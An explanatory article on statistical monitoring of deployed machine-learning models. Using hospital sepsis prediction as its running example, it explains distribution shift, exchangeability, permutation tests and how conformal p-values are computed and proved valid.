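# Testing whether deployed data are still exchangeable with conformal p-values

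## Why deployed data change and what a statistical test can say about it

Developers test a machine-learning model on past data and then use it on new data. Any claim they make about its reliability, such as an accuracy figure or a guaranteed error rate, assumes that the new data resemble the old. Conformal p-values are a statistical way to check this assumption while the model is running. They come from conformal prediction, a family of methods dating from the late 1990s that replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers containing the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

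Hospitals that predict sepsis have encountered this problem. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems, estimates each patient's risk from the hospital's electronic records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) describe its second version in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic released this version in 2022, and by the company's count, 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025. It computes a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes for each patient in the emergency department or on a ward.

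Before launch, each of the four health systems in that study tuned the model on records of its own past inpatients, the training data. A hospital that wants to check the model later needs a separate batch of past admissions, the calibration set, used only for comparison. A model fits its training records more closely than any others, so new patients would look odd beside them even if nothing had changed. The patients who arrive after launch, in order of arrival, form the deployment stream.

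That stream can change abruptly. The University of Michigan Hospital deactivated the first version of the model in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis had changed, and the model was raising spurious alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at Michigan and the other hospitals. Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The patients had clearly changed, but the study did not measure whether the model had become less accurate at all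 24 hospitals. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because cancelled surgery had left the hospitals with sicker patients on average.

Slower change also does damage. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives the example of a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010. Of 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, about 11 would have sepsis and about 89 would not. Compared with what its performance on 2008–2010 patients implied, the model would miss one more patient with sepsis and wrongly flag seven more without it.

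### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write X for what the model receives about a patient (age, temperature, laboratory results) and Y for the label, the fact it tries to predict, which here is whether the patient develops sepsis. A distribution assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of X and Y, and distribution shift is a change in the distribution that produces the data. The joint distribution splits in two ways,

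P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y),

where P(Y | X) means the probability of Y given X. Researchers classify shifts by the factor that has moved.

In covariate shift, the input distribution P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) gives the example of a sepsis model deployed on a much older population than it was trained on. A 90-year-old carries the same risk as before, but 90-year-olds now arrive daily and the training data contain few of them. A mild shift towards young adults is also covariate shift, but it is harmless because the training data contain plenty of young adults and their risk is low and easy to predict.

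Label shift is a change in P(Y), the proportion of patients with sepsis, while P(X | Y) stays the same. Septic patients look as they always did, and there are more or fewer of them. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the incidence of sepsis ranged from 2.2% to 7.1% across the four health systems. To see what such a gap does, suppose that a warning sign occurs in 60% of patients with sepsis and in 10% of the rest. Where 2.2% of patients have sepsis, a patient with the sign has it with probability

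0.6 × 0.022 / (0.6 × 0.022 + 0.1 × 0.978) ≈ 12%.

Where 7.1% have it, the same sign means a probability of about 31%, and a model that had learned the lower figure would badly underestimate the risk. (The real health systems differ in other ways too, so a move between them would not be pure label shift.)

Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in P(Y | X), for example when patients with the same readings now have a different chance of sepsis. Prinster and colleagues imagine a new microbial strain that is especially severe in children. A committee can also cause this shift by redefining the label. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the move from Sepsis-2, which relied on signs of inflammation, to Sepsis-3, which relies on failing organs, so a patient with identical readings could be septic under one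 definition and not the other.

Butler and colleagues consider pure cases less common in healthcare than cases where several factors change together, as happened in Michigan in 2020, when both the patients and the meaning of a fever had changed. The classification also doesn't reveal the cause of a change. In one of their fictional examples, a sepsis model fails at a new hospital. Investigators notice that the inputs differ and reweight the data, a standard correction for covariate shift, but performance barely improves. The new hospital's monitors give different readings for the same patient, so the right remedy was to calibrate the measurements.

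### Labels that come late

The most direct way to detect a harmful shift is to track the model's accuracy, which requires labels. Sepsis labels take time to obtain. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic if a standard organ-failure score worsened by at least two points between 48 hours before and 24 hours after a suspected infection. An infection counted as suspected only if staff cultured a body fluid and started a course of at least two antibiotic doses at around the same time. Nobody can assign this label when the model issues its score, and a septic patient whom nobody cultures or treats never receives it.

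*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine clinical use, whose parameters and alert thresholds stayed fixed throughout. One of them predicted sepsis, and its labels arrived 3 to 14 days late. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.80 before deployment, 0.79 in the first six months and 0.75 after that. Because only about 7% of cases had sepsis, detecting a drop of this size takes many labelled patients, so the hospital would learn of it well after the 3 to 14 days needed for any single label. For a diagnostic system in the same study, labels took up to eight weeks.

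The labels that do arrive can mislead, because an alert changes what the staff do. If it prompts them to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the definition of suspected infection, and the model looks more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues name this as a limitation of their own figures. Kopanitsa describes a related problem, in which earlier treatment changes the outcome that auditors later use to judge the model. If the treatment prevents organ failure, a correct alert may be recorded as a false one.

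The model's inputs are available at once. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) note in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that labels usually come late or never, so they recommend watching the inputs as an early warning.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

This week's patients will differ from last year's by chance even if the underlying population hasn't changed, so a hospital needs a rule for telling chance variation from a shift. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hypothesis tests with explicit error rates should replace the manual, sporadic checks now common. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

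A hypothesis test begins with a null hypothesis, a precise statement of what is true if nothing of interest is happening. For a coin, it might be that the coin is fair. For Dolin and colleagues, it is that the data before and after deployment have the same distribution. The tester then chooses a summary of the data and computes the p-value, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

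Suppose we suspect that a coin is biased towards heads, and then 20 tosses give 15 heads. A fair coin has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of 20 tosses, and 21,700 of them contain at least 15 heads. The p-value is 21,700 / 1,048,576, or about 0.021. Either the coin is biased, or it is fair and has given a result that occurs about once in 48 sets of 20 tosses. The calculation assumes that the coin is fair, so 2.1% is not the probability that it is fair. Someone who had just taken the coin from a new bank roll could reasonably still believe it was fair.

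To reach a decision, the tester fixes a threshold in advance, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is no larger than that. The false alarm rate, also called the type I error, is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and a valid p-value keeps it at or below the threshold. With 20 tosses, 14 heads give a p-value of 0.058, which is too large, so rejection takes 15 heads and the false alarm rate is 2.1%. (An alarm in this sense concerns the data as a whole. It has nothing to do with the alerts that a sepsis model raises about individual patients.)

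Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false, and it depends on how far the truth is from the null hypothesis. Suppose a test rejects the hypothesis that a coin is fair after 15 or more heads in 20 tosses. It rejects with probability 0.42 if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, but only 0.13 if the coin lands heads 60% of the time. A test can therefore have a low false alarm rate and still miss most biased coins, so a p-value above the threshold is poor evidence that the coin is fair. More tosses increase the power. With 100 tosses, the tester can reject at 59 or more heads, which gives a false alarm rate of 4.4% and a probability of 0.62 of rejecting when the coin lands heads 60% of the time.

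In a very large sample, a trivial difference can produce a tiny p-value. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared 48 measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory values, between three collections of intensive-care records, two American and one Swiss. Between the two American collections, 29 of the 48 measurements differed with p-values below 0.01 on all four summary statistics (mean, variance, minimum and maximum). Only 18 and 19 did in the two comparisons with the Swiss collection. Yet the American collections were the most alike when the researchers measured the size of the differences. Seven measurements differed to a medium or large degree between them, compared with 18 and 16 in the Swiss comparisons. The most likely reason is that the American collections hold more patients. A p-value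 depends on both the size of a shift and the amount of data, so nobody can judge the size from the p-value alone.

### Scores, and the order of arrival

A patient's record holds many values. Conformal methods reduce it to a single number, the nonconformity score, which is larger for stranger observations. A common choice, which Prinster and colleagues describe, is the absolute residual, |y − prediction|. For a model that predicts sepsis, y is 1 if the patient develops it and 0 if not. A patient with a predicted risk of 8% therefore scores 0.92 if sepsis follows and 0.08 if it does not. The hospital cannot compute this score until it knows whether the patient developed sepsis.

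Liu and colleagues mention a score that needs no label, the entropy of a classifier's output, which measures how undecided the classifier is. If the model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, … to the possible labels, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

The entropy is 1 bit for a sepsis risk of 50%, the maximum with two labels, and about 0.40 bits for a risk of 8%. The hospital can compute it as soon as the patient's data come in. But entropy cannot detect pure concept shift, in which P(Y | X) changes while P(X) does not. As long as the model stays fixed, entropy depends on X alone, so such a shift leaves its distribution unchanged. A hospital that monitored only entropy would miss the new strain in children for as long as children with the same readings kept arriving. The residuals would show the change, but only after the labels had come in.

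With either score, a conformal p-value ranks a new patient among the patients in the calibration set. Such comparisons commonly assume that the observations are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that knowing some of them does not help predict the others and that they all come from the same distribution. Sepsis scores are not independent if the hospital uses all of them. The median Michigan patient in the 2026 study had 93 predictions, which resemble one another because they belong to one person. Keeping one score per admission removes that dependence, but not the dependence among patients who infect each other in an outbreak.

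A test for shift can rely on a weaker assumption than IID. Suppose each hospital admission, old or new, has a score. If nothing has changed, every ordering of the scores is equally probable, whatever their distribution. A sequence with this property is called exchangeable. If high scores cluster among the latest admissions, the observed order starts to look unusual compared with random shuffles. A hospital using a sepsis model, like any user of a deployed model, needs to know whether the new data are exchangeable with the old.

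## Exchangeability written as a null hypothesis

To test whether new patients are exchangeable with old ones, a hospital needs exchangeability as a precise condition on probabilities. Write Z₁, …, Zₙ for the records of the n patients in the calibration set and Zₙ₊₁ for the record of the first patient after launch. Let f(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁) be the probability (for continuous measurements, the probability density) of observing the values z₁ to zₙ₊₁ in that order. A permutation σ is a rearrangement of the positions 1 to n+1. The sequence is exchangeable if

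f(z_σ(1), …, z_σ(n+1)) = f(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁)

for all possible values and every permutation σ. For two patients whose scores are either high or low, this only requires "high, then low" to be as probable as "low, then high". An infinite sequence is exchangeable if its first n terms are exchangeable for every n.

### Exchangeable data that are not independent

IID data always satisfy the formula, because their joint probability is a product with one factor per observation, and a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. But exchangeable data need not be IID. For example, suppose we draw balls without replacement from an urn that holds three red balls and two blue balls. The probability of red and then blue is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10, and the probability of blue and then red is 2/5 × 3/4, also 3/10. If we empty the urn, each of the ten possible colour sequences has probability 1/10, so the draws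 are exchangeable. They are not independent, because the second ball is red with probability 3/5 if we know nothing about the first, and with probability 1/2 if the first was red.

A shared cause can also make exchangeable data dependent. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) gives the example Wᵢ = Xᵢ + Z, where the Xᵢ are IID and Z is a single random quantity added to each. Suppose a laboratory analyser reads too high by an unknown amount that is the same for every patient, old or new. A high reading for one patient then makes a high reading for the next more likely, but every order of the readings is still equally probable.

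In an infinite exchangeable sequence, all dependence comes from a shared cause of this kind. This is de Finetti's theorem, which the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti first proved in 1929 for sequences of zeros and ones. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended it in 1955 to practically every kind of data that occurs in applications. In symbols, every exchangeable distribution R of an infinite sequence has the form

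R = ∫ Q^∞ μ(dQ).

Here Q is a distribution for one observation, Q^∞ is the distribution of an infinite sequence of independent draws from Q, and μ is a probability distribution over the possible choices of Q. So we can produce any infinite exchangeable sequence by choosing Q once at random from μ and then making independent draws from Q.

Suppose a bag contains two coins, one landing heads 60% of the time and the other 90%. We pick one blindly and toss it forever. The tosses are dependent, because a head makes it more likely that we hold the 90% coin. The probability of heads on the second toss is 0.75 before we see the first, and 0.78 after a head. Yet someone who watches this one sequence sees only independent tosses of one coin. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) makes this point about data in general, and presents its test of exchangeability as equally a test of IID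 because a single sequence is not enough to distinguish the two.

Vovk (2025) proves in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* that, for infinite sequences, every valid test of IID is also a valid test of exchangeability. Suppose a test rejects with probability at most 5% under every IID distribution. Its rejection probability under an exchangeable distribution is a weighted average of its rejection probabilities under IID distributions, so it is also at most 5%.

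The argument breaks down if the length of the sequence is fixed in advance, because de Finetti's theorem no longer holds. The emptied urn is a counterexample, since the colour of the last ball follows from the others. Vovk shows how much exchangeability and IID can differ. Suppose seven observations turn out to be the numbers 1 to 7 in some order. Dealing out a shuffled pack of seven cards numbered 1 to 7 gives an exchangeable sequence and makes this outcome certain, but no IID distribution gives it a probability above 7!/7⁷, or about 0.6%. Similarly, exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses has a probability of at most about 2.5% if the tosses are IID, whatever the bias of the coin. A tester who had chosen that outcome in advance could reject IID at the 0.05 threshold without any evidence against exchangeability.

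In both examples, the evidence against IID comes from the bag, which is the observed values with repetitions kept but order ignored. According to *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025), a finite sequence is compatible with IID if and only if both the sequence is compatible with exchangeability and its bag could have come from IID data. *Testing Independence of Exchangeable Random Variables* (2022) develops tests that use only the bag, by counting how many values occur once, how many twice, and so on. For example, if every value in a large dataset occurred exactly twice, we would suspect that someone had copied the records.

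The difference between exchangeability and i.i.d. sampling matters little for monitoring. A deployment stream has no fixed end, so if we assume exchangeability for all the patients who might ever arrive, de Finetti's theorem implies that the data are a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. An unusual set of values, ignoring their order, is also poor evidence of a shift. For example, getting exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses gives no reason to think that the coin changed halfway through.

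### The null hypothesis, word by word

Prinster and colleagues write the exchangeability null as

H₀: Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₙ₊₁ ~ F^ex,

where F^ex is the set of all exchangeable joint distributions. The symbol ~ here means that the sequence follows some member of the set, and nobody needs to know which. They call this hypothesis composite and nonparametric.

A composite hypothesis covers more than one distribution. "This coin has some probability p of landing heads, the same on every toss" is composite because it covers one distribution for each p between 0 and 1. "This coin is fair" covers only one distribution because it fixes the probability of every sequence of tosses, which is why we could calculate a p-value for 15 heads in 20 tosses by counting sequences.

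The hypothesis about p is still parametric, because a single number picks out one of its distributions. A hypothesis is nonparametric when no finite set of such numbers is enough to do this. The exchangeability null is nonparametric because it includes IID sampling from every distribution over patient records, however many measurements a record holds. It also includes mixtures of these, and distributions such as drawing without replacement from an urn, which aren't mixtures of IID distributions. A hospital therefore doesn't have to assume that its sepsis scores follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

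In return, the test has to meet a demanding standard. To be valid at threshold α, it must satisfy

P(reject H₀) ≤ α for every distribution P in F^ex.

It isn't obvious how any useful test could do this. The coin calculation used the probabilities given by the null hypothesis, and here the null hypothesis allows infinitely many sets of probabilities. (Prinster and colleagues also test nulls beyond exchangeability, which allow for certain shifts by giving observations unequal weights.)

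### Why so large a hypothesis can be tested

The solution is to treat the bag as given and look only at the order. Take three calibration patients and one new patient, whose scores are, in some order, 0.08, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.92. Call these values a, b, c and d. Given the bag, the probability that they arrived in the order a, b, c, d is

f(a, b, c, d) / [f(a, b, c, d) + f(a, b, d, c) + … + f(d, c, b, a)],

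with one term in the denominator for each of the 4! = 24 orders. We don't know f. But if the null hypothesis is true, all 24 terms are equal, so the fraction is 1/24 and f has cancelled out. The same holds for every other order. With n+1 distinct values, each order has probability 1/(n+1)!.

| Score of the new patient (last place) | The six orders that end with it |
|---|---|
| a = 0.08 | bcda, bdca, cbda, cdba, dbca, dcba |
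| b = 0.20 | acdb, adcb, cadb, cdab, dacb, dcab |
| c = 0.35 | abdc, adbc, badc, bdac, dabc, dbac |
| d = 0.92 | abcd, acbd, bacd, bcad, cabd, cbad |

Each score is last in six of the 24 orders, so the new patient has the highest score with probability 6/24 = 1/4. The scores rise all the way through in just one order, abcd. If the hospital decides in advance to raise an alarm only when four scores rise steadily, its false alarm rate is 1/24, or about 4.2%. Any other bag of four distinct values gives the same 1/24, so this is the false alarm rate under every exchangeable distribution that produces distinct scores. (Ties make some of the orders look alike, but each of the 24 rearrangements still has the same probability.)

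This is an example of a permutation test. In general, the tester chooses a statistic T, a number calculated from the sequence that is larger when the order is more suspicious. The p-value is the share of all orders for which T is at least as large as it is for the observed order. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this p-value is valid for every exchangeable distribution and every T, provided that the tester chooses T before seeing the data. The choice of T still affects the test's power. Suppose T is the average of the last two scores minus the average of the first two, and the scores arrive in the order b, a, d, c. Only four of the 24 orders put c and d in the last two places, and these share the largest value of T, so the p-value is 4/24, or about 0.17. If T had instead measured how far the scores fall over time, the same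 sequence would have had a high p-value.

The number of orders grows very quickly. Twenty patients have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, too many for a computer to check one by one, so testers usually draw M orders at random. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of drawn orders with T at least as large as observed) / (1 + M).

The 1 in the numerator stands for the observed order itself. For much of the twentieth century, researchers commonly left it out, which allowed a p-value of zero. As Angelopoulos and colleagues recount, Phipson and Smyth pointed out in 2010 that this omission can raise the false alarm rate far above the stated level.

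### From Fisher's tea cups to conformal prediction

Permutation tests go back to the British statistician Ronald Fisher. In *The Design of Experiments* (1935) he described a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. She receives eight cups in random order, knows that four are of each kind, and must pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone guessing gets them all right with probability 1/70, or about 1.4%. The experimenter knows that all the arrangements are equally likely because he randomized the order himself.

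In 1937 E. J. G. Pitman put permutation tests into their modern form, as significance tests that are valid for any distribution. If two samples come from the same population, every way of dividing the pooled values into two groups of the original sizes is equally likely. Monitoring a deployed model is closer to Pitman's case than to Fisher's, because nobody has shuffled the patients. The hypothesis under test is that all orderings of the patients are equally likely.

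In 1945, Frank Wilcoxon simplified the calculation by replacing the measurements with their ranks. Without ties, six pooled measurements always have the ranks 1 to 6, so the same table of probabilities works for every comparison of three values with three others. For example, if three old and three new patients are exchangeable, the new ones take the top three ranks with probability 1/20, because there are 20 equally likely ways to choose three ranks from six.

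Kuchibhotla traces rank tests and conformal prediction to the same fact. If real-valued observations are exchangeable and we break ties at random, their ranks are equally likely to be any permutation of 1 to n, whatever the distribution of the observations. A rank test like Wilcoxon's uses the ranks of a whole group, while conformal prediction uses only the rank of one new observation among the earlier ones.

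Nonconformity scores extend rank tests, which were designed for numbers, to data such as patient records and images. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, proves that any valid test of exchangeability for numbers is also valid for other data when applied to their scores. The scoring method may learn from all the data, including the new observations, as long as rearranging the observations rearranges their scores in the same way. Vovk tried this on the USPS dataset of 9,298 handwritten digits. Each image's score was its distance from the nearest image of the same digit divided by its distance from the nearest image of a different digit. A classical rank test that compares neighbouring values in the sequence then gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, so the digits were not in exchangeable order.

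This transfer from numbers to other data works for exchangeability but not for IID, as another of Vovk's examples shows. If we draw 1,000 IID numbers between 0 and 1 and score each one 1 if it is at least as large as the median of the others and 0 if not, exactly 500 of the scores will always be 1. A coin tossed 1,000 times would land heads exactly 500 times with probability at most 2.5%, so a test of IID applied to the scores could reject it although the original numbers were IID. The scores are still exchangeable. Vovk notes that many of the procedures statisticians have traditionally called "tests of randomness", meaning tests of IID, in fact test exchangeability.

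### Jumps, trends and serial dependence

The null hypothesis is false whenever some order of the same values is more probable than another. An abrupt change in the distribution makes it false because values typical of the new distribution cluster at the end. *Exchangeability testing on a fixed dataset*, a tutorial for MAPIE, a software library of conformal methods, uses simulated data whose distribution changes abruptly halfway through. Five of the library's six tests reject exchangeability. The sixth does not, because it mainly reacts when p-values are consistently small or consistently large, and this change produced many of both, whose effects cancelled out.

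A gradual trend also violates the null hypothesis, even if neighbouring patients are almost indistinguishable. Suppose patients are independent and the probability of a high score rises gradually from 10% in January to 20% in December. Exchangeability requires that a January patient scoring high and a December patient scoring low be as probable as the reverse, but the first has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and the second 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

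Exchangeable observations must all have the same distribution when taken one at a time, but Kuchibhotla notes that this is not sufficient. The exception is serial dependence, in which each observation depends on those just before it. Suppose the first patient's score is high or low with probability 1/2 each, and every later score matches the previous one with probability 0.9. Every patient, taken alone, then has a 50% chance of a high score, today and in ten years' time. Now compare two orders of the same bag:

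P(high, high, low, low) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0405

P(high, low, high, low) = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

The first is 81 times as probable as the second. A hospital outbreak could produce such runs, and so could including several scores from each patient. A test may therefore correctly reject exchangeability even though the distribution of the individual scores has never changed. This makes the tests harder to use on naturally dependent streams, which researchers have since studied in experiments. Not all dependence causes this problem, because some kinds don't favour any order, such as the dependence between patients created by the analyser that reads too high for everyone.

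### Why the calibration set is part of the null hypothesis

Suppose a hospital installs a sepsis model, and its patients differ from the calibration patients from the first day, but their distribution doesn't change after that. If the new patients are independent draws from that distribution, the deployment stream is IID and so exchangeable. A valid test of exchangeability that uses only this stream would raise an alarm no more often than its false alarm rate allows, however unsuitable the model was. It could detect only changes that happened after launch.

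The null hypothesis is that the calibration data and the new data are jointly exchangeable. Suppose five calibration patients have scores between 0.1 and 0.3, and five new patients have scores between 0.6 and 0.9. Neither group has to look unusual on its own. But if all ten scores are exchangeable, the probability that the new patients have the five highest is 1/252, or about 0.4%, because there are 252 ways to choose five places from ten.

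The null hypothesis does not have to include the training data. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, when the model is trained on separate data, the calibration and new observations only need to be exchangeable given the training data. The scoring rule is then fixed in advance and scores both groups in the same way.

### What shuffling does to a test

Shuffling the data before the test destroys the evidence against exchangeability, which lies in their order. A thorough shuffle makes every order of the same values equally likely, as the null hypothesis requires, even if the original sequence contained a jump. A valid test will therefore reject the shuffled sequence no more often than its false alarm rate. A permutation test also shuffles the data, but it keeps the original order and compares it with the shuffled ones to find out how unusual it is.

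Vovk demonstrated the effect on the USPS digits with a running measure of evidence against exchangeability, which starts at 1 and tends to grow when the null hypothesis is false. It ended at 4.71 × 10¹⁸ with the images in their original order and at 0.0142 after a random shuffle. For 740 records of absence from work at a Brazilian courier company, the final values were 100.50 in the original order and 0.00841 after shuffling.

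Shuffling the data before a test of exchangeability is an easy mistake to make, because people commonly shuffle a dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. MAPIE's tutorial warns against shuffling before the test and turns it off when splitting the data. It also says that the order of the samples must be representative of what will happen after deployment.

Prinster and colleagues note that data arriving in a batch can be put in random order. For example, a hospital that receives one file of admissions a day can shuffle the patients within each file and keep the files in sequence. The test will then miss any pattern within a single day, but it can still detect a difference between this month's patients and last year's.

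## The conformal p-value and what a small one shows

A conformal p-value measures how strange the newest observation looks compared with earlier ones. It is the p-value of a permutation test whose statistic is the newest observation's score. The people who devised it wanted to know how far to trust a single prediction and were not studying distribution shift.

### From lottery tickets to ranks

Vladimir Vovk, one of the inventors of conformal prediction, studied in Moscow under Andrei Kolmogorov, whose 1933 axioms are the basis of probability theory. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the two met about once a week for three years, when Kolmogorov was interested in Bernoulli sequences. These are strings of zeros and ones whose order has no regularity a computer program could find, even given the number of each.

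An ideal test would search for every such regularity at once. In *Machine-Learning Applications of Algorithmic Randomness*, Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders (1999) explain that this test exists in theory but no computer can carry it out. They and their colleagues looked for practical approximations.

In 1998, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik's *Learning by Transduction* described a first approximation to the conformal p-value, using a lottery with a £1 ticket whose prize depends on the data. The rules, chosen in advance, must keep the average prize at or below £1 for IID data from any continuous distribution. The probability of a prize of £20 or more is then at most 1/20, because otherwise the average would exceed £1. They tried the idea on handwritten digits, each a 2 or a 7, and calculated the prize for each new digit under both labels. A large prize made a label implausible. When both labels gave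 large prizes, they regarded the data themselves as "hardly possible", and in their experiments predictions for such data were typically very poor.

A year later, Vovk and colleagues replaced the prize with a rank. They sorted all the examples, including the new one, from the strangest to the most ordinary, and divided the new one's position by the number of examples. Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1999), in *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility*, described the same method. It gives one p-value for each label that the new example might have, and the largest of them is the example's credibility. When they introduced the formula, Vovk and colleagues already interpreted low credibility as a sign that either the training set is not random or the new examples do not represent it, as when the training images show digits and the new ones show letters.

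The standard account of the theory is Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer's 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Its second edition added a chapter on using conformal tests to protect machine-learning algorithms against changes in the data distribution.

### Two versions of the formula

Write s₁, …, sₙ for the scores of the calibration set and sₙ₊₁ for the score of the new observation. The conservative conformal p-value is

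p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least sₙ₊₁) / (n + 1).

The 1 in the numerator stands for the new observation itself. The randomized version is

p = (G + u·E) / (n + 1),

where G is the number of scores larger than sₙ₊₁, E is the number equal to it (always at least 1, because the new score equals itself), and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that a computer draws independently of the data. Prinster and colleagues note that setting u = 1 gives the conservative version, so the randomized value is never the larger of the two.

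Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration scores and exactly one of them is higher than a new patient's score, with no ties. The conservative p-value is (1 + 1)/100 = 0.02. The randomized one is (1 + u)/100, which lies between 0.01 and 0.02. Ties widen the gap between the two p-values. If four of the other calibration scores equal the new patient's, perhaps because the model rounds its predictions, the conservative p-value rises to 0.06 and the randomized one lies between 0.01 and 0.06.

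In the earlier example with four patients, the highest score came last in 6 of the 24 orders, or 1/4, and the conservative formula also gives 1/4. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that counting scores always gives the same answer as listing orders, because each of the n+1 observations comes last in n! of the (n+1)! orders.

### Why small values are rare if nothing has changed

A valid p-value must satisfy P(p ≤ α) ≤ α under every exchangeable distribution. To prove this for the conservative version, let k be α(n+1) rounded down. Call a score extreme if at most k of the n+1 scores, including itself, are at least as large. Then p ≤ α exactly when the new score is extreme.

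A bag of n+1 scores contains at most k extreme ones, because every extreme score is at least as large as the smallest extreme score, and by definition at most k scores in the bag are that large. Given the bag, exchangeability makes the new observation equally likely to be any of the n+1 observations, so its score is extreme with probability at most k/(n+1), which is at most α. This bound holds for every bag, so it also holds on average over all bags.

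Without ties, the probability is exactly k/(n+1). With 99 calibration scores, thresholds of 0.05 and 0.055 both give a false alarm rate of exactly 5%. Ties can make the rate much lower. If all the scores are equal, the conservative p-value is always 1 and the test never rejects.

Randomization removes this slack. Suppose a value occurs E times in the bag and G scores are larger. The new observation has this value with probability E/(n+1). If it does, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between G/(n+1) and (G+E)/(n+1), an interval whose length equals that probability. The intervals for the different values fit together without gaps from 0 to 1, so p is uniform between 0 and 1 and P(p ≤ α) = α for every α. The table shows this for a bag that holds 0.08, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.92.

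| Score of the new observation | Probability | Randomized p | Conservative p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 1/4 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 1/2 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.08 | 1/4 | 0.75 to 1 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the conservative test rejects with probability 1/4, because it rejects only when the score is 0.92. The randomized test also rejects half the time when the score is 0.20, which raises its total rejection probability to 1/2.

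Randomizing makes the p-value exactly uniform, but two analysts with the same data can then get different p-values. With a threshold of 0.015, the patient whose randomized p-value lies between 0.01 and 0.02 would lead to a rejection half the time. Kuchibhotla instead breaks ties by adding a tiny random amount to every score before ranking. When there are no ties to break, the result no longer depends on chance, but p can take only the values 1/(n+1), 2/(n+1) and so on up to 1. The conservative version is usually good enough for a single decision. Exact uniformity is more useful for combining p-values over a stream, where successive randomized values can also be independent.

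### How small a p-value can be

With n calibration patients, the conservative p-value cannot fall below 1/(n+1), so a hospital needs at least 19 patients to reject at 0.05, 99 at 0.01 and 999 at 0.001. With 18, the smallest possible value is 1/19, or about 0.053, so a test at 0.05 could never reject.

*A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) contains an example that shows this limit. Nineteen past observations are whole numbers between 10 and 22, and the score of each number is its distance from the average of all twenty, including the new one. If the new number is 23, its p-value is 2/20, because the 10 is further from the average. If the new number is 24, it is the furthest from the average and its p-value is 1/20, the same as it would be if the new number were 1,000.

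This insensitivity comes from the null hypothesis. One of twenty exchangeable observations has to be the strangest, and the newest has a 1/20 chance of being that one, however strange that one is. A tester who assumed the numbers followed a bell curve could report a much smaller p-value for 1,000, but it would be valid only if that assumption was correct.

The randomized p-value can fall below 1/(n+1), but how far below depends only on the random number u, so it isn't evidence against exchangeability. With 99 calibration scores, p = 0.0001 means that the new score was the highest, which puts p below 0.01, and that u happened to be 0.01.

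More calibration data make p-values finer but leave fewer observations for training the model. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes a software package with ways around this trade-off. One is to train the model repeatedly, leaving out a different part of the data each time, so that every observation can serve for both training and calibration. This makes the p-values finer, but the guarantees vary by method and are not equivalent to the exact one. The package can also fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores and read arbitrarily small p-values from it. This gives up the guarantee altogether, and Hennhöfer and colleagues don't count the method as conformal.

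### From a small p-value to a shift

Prinster and colleagues treat an extreme conformal p-value as evidence against exchangeability, and so of a distribution shift. If the hospital's new patient has p = 0.02, either the null hypothesis is false or something rare has happened, as with the 15 heads in 20 tosses. Under the null hypothesis, a p-value this small has a probability of at most 2%.

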